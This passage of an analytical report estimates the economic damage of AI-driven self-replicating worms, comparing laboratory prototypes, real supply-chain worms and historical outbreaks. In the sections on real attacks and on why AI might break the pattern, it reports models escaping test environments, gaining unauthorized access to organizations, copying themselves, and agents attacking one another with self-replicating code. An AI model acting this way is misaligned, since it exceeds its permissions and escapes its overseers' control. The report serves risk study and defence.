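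He also objects to the word "self-replicating", because spreading one model across many devices is not the same as putting a full copy on each. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere. He is right about the terminology, but a business whose machines stop working loses the same amount whether or not each machine holds a complete model.

Bailey and the Toronto researchers largely agree on the economics. Bailey says AI will not do "new stuff" but will change the balance of costs between attackers and defenders. Guan and colleagues argue that skilled attackers could always tailor attacks, but only to a few targets at a time, while worms reached many machines with methods that suited only some of them. A worm that tailors its own attacks would remove that trade-off. Each attack would still look familiar, as Bailey might point out, but an old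 kind of attack can do more harm than a clever new one if it becomes cheap enough to try on everyone.

Engadget also asked whether the research was marketing, since Anthropic filed to go public soon afterwards. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies worry about one another's recklessness. Motive matters less here than it did for mi2g, because Anthropic reported its set-up and results, and outsiders could see how easy the test was.

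Anthropic and its critic, Bailey, both recommend familiar defenses. Bailey lists patching, isolating devices and using good passwords. Anthropic suggests that internet providers warn customers with infected devices and limit their access, as providers did during the Mirai outbreak. It also points to the UK's ban on easily guessed default passwords.

### Attacks on real systems

In late 2026 the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid still described AI-driven worms as experiments rather than observed cases, in *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo*. The absence of reports is weak evidence that none have occurred, because investigators can seldom tell from an infected computer whether a person or a model chose the method of attack. Real attacks have, however, had one or the other of the two ingredients.

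Several ordinary worms spread in 2026 through the public libraries of ready-made code that programmers build into their software. Such a worm steals a programmer's login details, uses them to publish infected versions of that programmer's code, and reaches whoever installs it next. Trent (2026) writes in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that these worms went from novel to routine within the year.

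The best-known family is Shai-Hulud. On 8 October 2026, researchers found it in a package that programmers download about 12,000 times a week, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). They found it about 11 minutes after the package was published. At the usual rate, programmers would have downloaded the package about 13 times by then, though removing it took longer. The worm searched for login details, including in settings files for AI programming tools, and could wipe a victim's files if the victim canceled a stolen login. The law firm's account gives no indication that a language model controlled the worm.

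AI played a slightly larger part in a campaign called testmetest. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that the campaign infected 42 code repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, and that automatic features of AI programming assistants could start the malicious code. The assistants were an entry point for the malware but did not plan its spread.

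Other attackers have used AI to plan or carry out break-ins, with no reports of programs that copy themselves. In November 2026 Google said it had seen criminals automate both the search for flaws and the attacks on them "without a human in the loop for the first time", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The system used newly released fixes to build attacks on the flaws they repaired, and its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google learned of it because someone left a server exposed, so similar systems may well have gone unnoticed.

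The number of victims is clearer for an August campaign against print-management software. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the campaign began four days after the software's flaws became public and hit hundreds of organizations. The attacker probably used AI to build the attacks and choose targets. If so, AI-assisted attacks that don't copy themselves have already hit many more organizations than the number of machines any laboratory worm has infected.

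Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. These cases show that models can attack real systems by accident, which is different from copying themselves to those systems.

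The next table puts the laboratory and real cases side by side.

| Case | Copied itself? | What AI did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto prototype | Yes, on a closed network | Chose and carried out the attacks | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
| Anthropic's device test | No, a large model installed a smaller one | Carried out the spread through open entrances | 7 or 8 of 8 imitation devices |
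| Mini Shai-Hulud, an earlier wave | Yes | Nothing reported | 314 software packages |
| testmetest | Yes | Assistants could start the code | 42 repositories |
| Print-software attacks | Not reported | Probably helped build attacks and pick targets | Hundreds of organizations |

Real attacks also suffer from faulty code, as the Toronto worm did. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs that did not work appeared online. Google thinks many AI attack tools currently give up stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch, but it expects them to improve.

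### What the attacks have cost

The reports on these worms count packages, repositories and organizations but give no total for the damage. These counts are hard to convert into financial losses because one repository may hold a hobby project while another supplies code to thousands of companies. Stolen login details can also cause losses months later, in attacks that nobody connects to the worm.

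The clearest dollar figures are for stolen access to cloud accounts rather than for worms. Attackers have broken into companies' accounts and run up bills for AI services, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day. The worst cases that Google's security subsidiary Mandiant handled in 2026 reached $1 million, according to Help Net Security. That is a large loss for one victim, but the smallest event on Johansmeyer's list cost 800 times as much.

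Mirai did not involve AI, but it gives some idea of what an attack by a botnet of cheap devices can cost. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue from one Mirai attack. The attack also disrupted Amazon and PayPal, so the total loss must have been higher, but Sony's figure suggests that a widely noticed outage can cost an individual company fairly little if it ends quickly.

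## What the record predicts for more capable replicators

AI-driven worms have so far caused too little damage for anyone to project future losses from their history. Forecasts for more capable replicators, meaning programs that copy themselves, therefore have to start from older worms or from a model that ignores them. Depending on the method, the estimates range from under $1 billion to $3.5 trillion. Most of that gap comes from a few assumptions about how far a worm spreads, what it does to each machine, and whether the old outbreaks are a fair guide.

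### A line from Morris to NotPetya

The simplest projection joins the Morris worm and NotPetya and extends the line. From $10 million in 1988 to $10 billion in 2017, the loss grew a thousandfold in 29 years, so it doubled about every 2.9 years. If L₁ and L₂ are the two losses and t is the number of years between them, the projection for 2030, 13 years after NotPetya, is

L₂ × (L₂ / L₁)^(13/t)

This gives about $220 billion. The next table applies the formula to other starting points, always ending with NotPetya at $10 billion. Amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

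| Starting point | Loss at the start | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988), top of the Harvard range | $10 million | $220 billion |
| Morris (1988), McAfee's figure | $97 million | $80 billion |
| ILOVEYOU (2000), Computer Economics | $8.75 billion | $11 billion |
| MyDoom (2004), Computer Economics | $4 billion | $25 billion |
| MyDoom (2004), mi2g | $38 billion | $2.6 billion |

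The same method that predicts a $220 billion worm predicts one that costs a quarter as much as NotPetya if it uses mi2g's figure for MyDoom. The two projections differ 85-fold.

The line from Morris also fits the years between its endpoints badly. It implies a worst loss of about $170 million in 2000, when ILOVEYOU cost at least $7.7 billion. Nearly all the growth in losses came in the first 12 years, while the number of internet users rose some 800-fold. There were 6 billion users in 2025, so their number cannot rise that much again. Any further rise in losses has to come from larger losses per user or per machine, which a line through two totals does not measure.

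### If the heavy tail stays the same

Another approach is to assume that nothing changes and estimate how often a very large loss should occur. In Henderson and colleagues' insurance-claims model, a cyber event costing $100 billion to $250 billion occurs about once in 206 years. That is roughly a 5 percent chance in any ten years, though the estimate is very uncertain. They also count five natural disasters in the past 20 years that cost more than $100 billion after inflation, two of them more than $200 billion. In their model, a $200 billion cyber event is about 20 times rarer than a natural disaster of that size.

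AI-driven worms are a reason to doubt that the tail will stay the same, but the model can still show how much a change would matter. If AI made events ten times as frequent without changing their sizes, a $200 billion loss would occur about once in 21 years, which is close to a 40 percent chance per decade. If AI instead made every event ten times as costly but no more frequent, a $200 billion loss would be as common as a $20 billion loss is in the model now, about once in 28 years, or a 30 percent chance per decade. Either change would turn a remote risk into one that insurers and governments would have to plan for.

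The list of past worms gives a similar answer. Four costly worms appeared in the 20 years after 2004, and if their sizes follow no trend, the next one has a 1 in 18 chance of setting a record. That implies about a 1 percent chance of a new record in a given year. In the six years from 1999 through 2004, 13 costly worms appeared. If AI brought that pace back, the yearly chance would start at about 12 percent, even if no single worm were worse than before.

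### Changing the three factors

The tail estimates represent AI's effect as a single multiplier. Splitting damage into machines infected, loss per machine and spillover is more useful, because AI probably affects the three factors differently. The next table gives a low case and a high case.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 2 million household devices | 8 million business computers |
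| Owner's loss per machine | $100 | $15,000 |
| Outsiders' loss per dollar the owners lose | $1 | $2 |
| Total loss | $400 million | $360 billion |

In the low case, an AI-driven worm spreads among cheap devices, and its operators use them to knock websites offline. A botnet called Kimwolf has already infected more than 2 million devices, mostly off-brand television boxes, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. Such a box costs about $55, so $100 per device covers a replacement and some trouble for the owner. The $200 million left to cover outsiders' losses is more than 70 times what Sony said it lost to a Mirai attack, but the total is still below Johansmeyer's threshold for a cyber catastrophe.

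In the high case, the worm destroys data on company computers. A worm has reached eight million computers before. *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) reports that this many computers infected with Blaster, a 2003 worm, contacted Microsoft for the removal tool. The $15,000 per machine is between what NotPetya cost per machine at Maersk and at Merck. The $2 for outsiders is based on the study of customers of NotPetya's victims, corrected for its low count of the victims' own losses.

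The high case costs 900 times as much as the low one. The loss per machine accounts for a factor of 150, the number of machines for 4, and spillover for 1.5. Blaster also shows that the number of machines matters less than the loss per machine, since it infected millions of computers but does not appear on Johansmeyer's list. If 8 million machines cost $200 each, as in Cyence's estimate for the CrowdStrike failure, the total is only $1.6 billion.

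The loss per machine is also the factor that AI changes least directly. It depends mainly on whether the worm's author wants to destroy data and on whose computers the worm reaches. A language model mostly increases the number of machines within reach. In the illustration, giving a worm ten flaws to choose from instead of one raised the share of vulnerable computers eightfold. If AI increased NotPetya's reach that much and changed nothing else, a $10 billion loss would become $80 billion. A model could also raise the loss per machine by recognizing which computers matter most to a company, but no test has measured this.

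The high case probably overstates the loss per machine, because few companies depend on each computer as heavily as Merck did. Spillover is harder to judge. Customers of the companies NotPetya infected mostly coped by buying from someone else, which they couldn't do if a worm hit every supplier in an industry. But the more companies a worm infects, the fewer outsiders are left to suffer spillover.

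Finance might not follow the formula. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned that a disruption at one critical point, such as an attack on payments, trading or access to deposits, could grow into a wider loss of confidence. A bank run costs far more than repairing the computers that set it off, so a fixed spillover ratio would not capture it. The record offers little support for this fear so far. Slammer shut down most of Bank of America's cash machines, but no run on the bank followed. However, the machines were working again before most customers had reason to worry, and a worm that kept them shut for two weeks would be a harder test.

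### Scenarios built without the record

Martin Eling, an insurance scholar whose estimates appeared earlier, doubts that past losses can show how bad an extreme event would be. His reasons, given in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, are that the data are sparse, victims sometimes hide their losses, and attackers keep changing their tools. The alternative is to imagine an attack and calculate its cost.

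The best-known scenario for a worm dates from 2004. Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both studied Slammer, imagined a government that spent months preparing a worm to do as much economic damage as possible to the United States. The worm infects 50 million Windows computers, wipes their disks and leaves many unable to start. Bekker reports that they estimated $50 billion or more in direct damage, and more than $100 billion with slightly worse assumptions. They counted lost work, repair time, lost data and ruined equipment, but not effects on other companies or critical infrastructure. Stuart Staniford, who also worked on the paper, took his name off it because he thought the estimate was too low.

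NotPetya is a partial test of that scenario, since a government built it and it destroyed data. By the published count it infected at most about 200,000 machines, far fewer than the 50 million Weaver and Paxson assumed. But their $50 billion comes to only $1,000 per machine, while Maersk lost about $6,000 per machine and Merck at least $17,000. Their estimate was therefore far too high on reach, at least for this worm, and far too low on the loss per machine. These errors partly cancel, so their total is only five times NotPetya's $10 billion. NotPetya's makers may also have been holding back, unlike the attacker Weaver and Paxson described.

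Eling, Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco modeled six attacks on the United States. A worm could cause most of them, though none is specifically a worm attack.

| Scenario | Estimated US loss |
|---|---|
| Hospitals lose their records and scheduling systems | $6.2–62.1 billion |
| Several critical sectors fail at once | $24.2–47.1 billion |
| Attackers hold industrial control systems to ransom | $11.6–34.8 billion |
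| City services stop | $23.3 billion |
| Major internet carriers fail for about a week | $1.5 billion |
| A large cloud provider fails | $0.54–1.26 billion |

Henderson and colleagues put the same study's range at $0.7 billion to $35 billion, and neither source explains the difference. They also report that earlier scenario studies, which had no common method, estimated losses of 0.2 to 2 percent of national output. Johansmeyer used the same range as his threshold for a significant loss, so his threshold may only reflect the spread of those estimates.

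Eling's model is a form of input-output analysis, the method behind the widest range for NotPetya, that also allows for how quickly each sector recovers. Leaving out the spread from one sector to the next, and assuming a steady recovery, the calculation is roughly

loss = ½ × daily output × share lost at the start × days to recover

If a sector produces $1 billion a day, loses 40 percent of its capacity and recovers steadily over 14 days, it loses $2.8 billion in output. Doubling the recovery time doubles the loss. The hospital estimate can vary tenfold because nobody knows how fast hospitals would recover or how much care they could provide in the meantime.

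The two lowest estimates look too low. Models of this kind measure one sector's reliance on another by how much it buys. A shop spends little on its internet connection but may be unable to take card payments without it, so the model can miss most of its dependence. Lloyd's range for an outage at a large American cloud provider, $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, is about 12 times the range in the table. The CrowdStrike failure was easy to repair, yet Cyence put its cost at $1.7 billion. Parametrix put it at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies alone, excluding Microsoft.

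Eling points out that even $62 billion is 0.3 percent of American output. The 2011 tsunami in Japan cost an estimated $210 billion and Hurricane Katrina about $125 billion, and insurers and reinsurers covered part of both. He concludes that extreme cyber losses are generally insurable, but stresses how uncertain the figures are.

The Lloyd's scenario of an attack on the global financial system is far larger, with losses of $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer finds it not credible because a single event would have to be more than ten times as large as 25 years of cyber catastrophes combined, and more than 80 percent as large as 23 years of natural disasters. This objection persuades only those who already accept that the past is a good guide. The loss comes to $700 billion a year, under 1 percent of world output even at the 2017 level, which is very large but not obviously absurd.

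To cause such a loss, a worm would have to infect 50 million computers, as in Weaver and Paxson's scenario, cost their owners $23,000 per computer, as NotPetya did at Merck, and cost outsiders twice as much as it cost the owners. No worm has yet combined such wide reach with such severe damage. ILOVEYOU reached 47 million systems by the highest count but did little to most of them, while NotPetya did enormous damage to each company it entered but entered few. The forecast depends more on whether AI could make that combination possible than on any trend line.

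### Why AI might break the pattern

A single fix can't stop an AI-driven worm that can exploit other flaws, and defenders may also have less time to fix each one. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that in over 70 percent of cases this year, software makers had almost no time to repair a flaw before attackers used it. The share was less than half that in 2021, when makers typically had close to 300 days. If this is right, it undermines patching, which probably did the most to end the run of costly worms.

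The figure covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, though, and these are a small part of all flaws. The trend may also look steeper than it is. A chart in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF paper by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), measures the time from a flaw's publication to its first confirmed use. If the data group flaws by publication year, a flaw from 2026 can appear only if attackers used it within months, because slower attacks have not happened yet. Even so, the share of these flaws used on or before the day of publication has risen for years, and that part of the trend is hard to dismiss.

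Some devices cannot receive fixes. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who teaches at Harvard, told Scripps News that the way to repair a flawed home router is to throw it away and buy another. He does not consider the risk new, but he thinks AI can exploit such flaws much faster and on a larger scale.

Infection could also become almost free. Besides running on its victims' chips, a worm could cover its costs by selling the computing power of captured devices through online freelancing sites or by stealing people's accounts with commercial AI companies, two methods that Anthropic describes, according to TechRadar. An AI company could close a stolen account, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model. Built-in safeguards wouldn't help much either, because almost any method of removing them works, Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Engadget.

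An AI-driven worm might also improve as it spreads, which no earlier worm could do. In one of Anthropic's tests, copies of a model inherited notes from earlier attempts, and their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent later, Scripps News reports. According to Engadget, the copies got better at getting a model running on a new machine, which is one step in spreading. The test did not include breaking in. The models themselves did not change, and Michael Bailey, the worm researcher at Georgia Tech, notes that a botnet would have to retrain them to alter its behavior more deeply.

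The most unusual possibility is that copies of a model pursue goals of their own. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Anthropic gave three copies of Claude conflicting instructions about how to rewrite the same program, and they attacked one another with self-copying code. The experiment recreated a kind of conflict that Anthropic says it had already seen in real use. The agents were still trying to finish their assigned tasks, so this is poor evidence that a model would spread for its own sake. It does show that a worm can appear without anyone setting out to write one.

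The quiet years after 2004 may have depended on the motives of the few people able to release a destructive worm. Those motives can't prevent a worm that arises as a side effect of ordinary work.

### Why the past might still apply

A capable replicator still needs more computing power than cheap devices have, and copying a model produces easily noticed network traffic. Both limits will loosen as models shrink and improve, so they are a better guide to the next year or two than to the next decade.

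Defenders have the same tools. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its skill at hacking. Adrian and colleagues report that in internal tests it found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic then gave technology and financial companies access so they could repair such flaws before attackers exploited them. Developers can also use AI to remove flaws before release, so worms cannot exploit them.

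After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and thousands of owners have to install it. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) argues that this gives attackers the advantage. In May, according to the article, attackers were still held back because the strongest models were not widely available and the specialized software that banks use is harder to attack than public code. The article expected both protections to erode quickly. A month later, the Toronto team published its worm, which ran on a model anyone can download, although it attacked known weaknesses on machines without defenses.

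The time to react inside a company is shrinking as well. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, 65 percent less than the year before. This measures people and their tools, not worms, and NotPetya had infected 10,000 computers at Merck in a fraction of that time. Adrian and colleagues think the main danger for finance is that AI could find weaknesses in software that many institutions share and exploit them everywhere at once.

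Johansmeyer argues that easy repair limits the cost of any event, but the evidence is mostly that no larger event has happened. The argument also assumes that the worm is gone. If a worm kept returning through devices nobody can fix, owners would have to repeat the repairs, and if it ruined equipment, as Weaver and Paxson imagined, they would have to wait for replacements. Still, damage from a worm is easier to repair than damage from a hurricane, and AI does not obviously change that. Companies with good backups recovered from NotPetya no matter how the worm had entered.

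Those who use past outbreaks to judge the risk of self-copying AI also disagree about which outbreaks to use. Anthropic points to Kimwolf, and Michael Bailey to Mirai. Both botnets spread widely among neglected devices, but neither caused losses close to those of the worst worms. If AI replicators resemble them, the likely result is a lasting nuisance with occasional serious disruption. NotPetya would instead suggest a rare and very expensive event, and the email worms would suggest frequent outbreaks that end within days. The forecast therefore depends mostly on which outbreak is chosen. For the next year or so, botnets look like the closest match, since researchers expect small models to spread first on cheap devices.

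In 2026, officials have warned about AI and cyber catastrophes without saying how much one would cost. The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said advanced models could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*. The IMF's articles describe how banks could run short of cash or sell assets in a hurry, but they do not estimate the loss or its probability. They are good evidence that regulators take the risk seriously, but they do not help anyone choose between a $10 billion forecast and a $1 trillion one.

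### What would settle it

Those who expect a break from the past need to show that an AI-driven worm can spread through a network with ordinary defenses, where most machines are up to date and someone is monitoring them. The successful tests so far have used machines with planted weaknesses or open entrances. Those who expect a break also need to show that the worm could reach computers whose failure is expensive, because infecting only household devices would cause damage close to the low case.

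Those who expect continuity need to show that defenders can remove infections faster than a worm creates them. If the number of infected devices doubles every three days when nobody intervenes, it grows by about 26 percent a day, and defenders would have to clean about a fifth of all infected devices every day to hold it level. If they cleaned only a tenth, the number would still double in less than a week. Companies with security staff can probably clean their devices fast enough. It is much less clear whether internet providers could do so for millions of households that do not know anything is wrong. Removing infections worked against Mirai, but each new version of Mirai needed human programmers.

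Both sides could also learn from the next large outbreak of any kind. Useful figures would be how many machines were infected, how long the fixes had been available, and how much the victims' customers lost. For NotPetya, nine years later, the only reliable figure of the three is how long the fixes had been available.

### Deaths and loss of control

None of these forecasts measures harm to people. WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel surgeries, as Eling recalls, but delayed operations add almost nothing to its estimated cost of $4 billion to $8 billion. An attack on emergency calls or hospital equipment could kill people and still rank low on a list of economic losses, while the email worms at the top of Johansmeyer's list mostly wasted people's time.

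Dollar figures measure control even less well. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, have all called self-replication a warning sign because systems that spread may become harder to control. The worry is that nobody could shut such a system down, whatever it did in the meantime. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic fears a replicator might break into data centers to grow faster, though Anthropic's experiments did not show this. A replicator that spread quietly and damaged nothing would cause almost no economic loss until someone, or the replicator itself, used the infected machines. Two million television boxes that no person controlled would fit the low case, at $400 million, which is less than Delta estimated it lost to CrowdStrike's faulty update.
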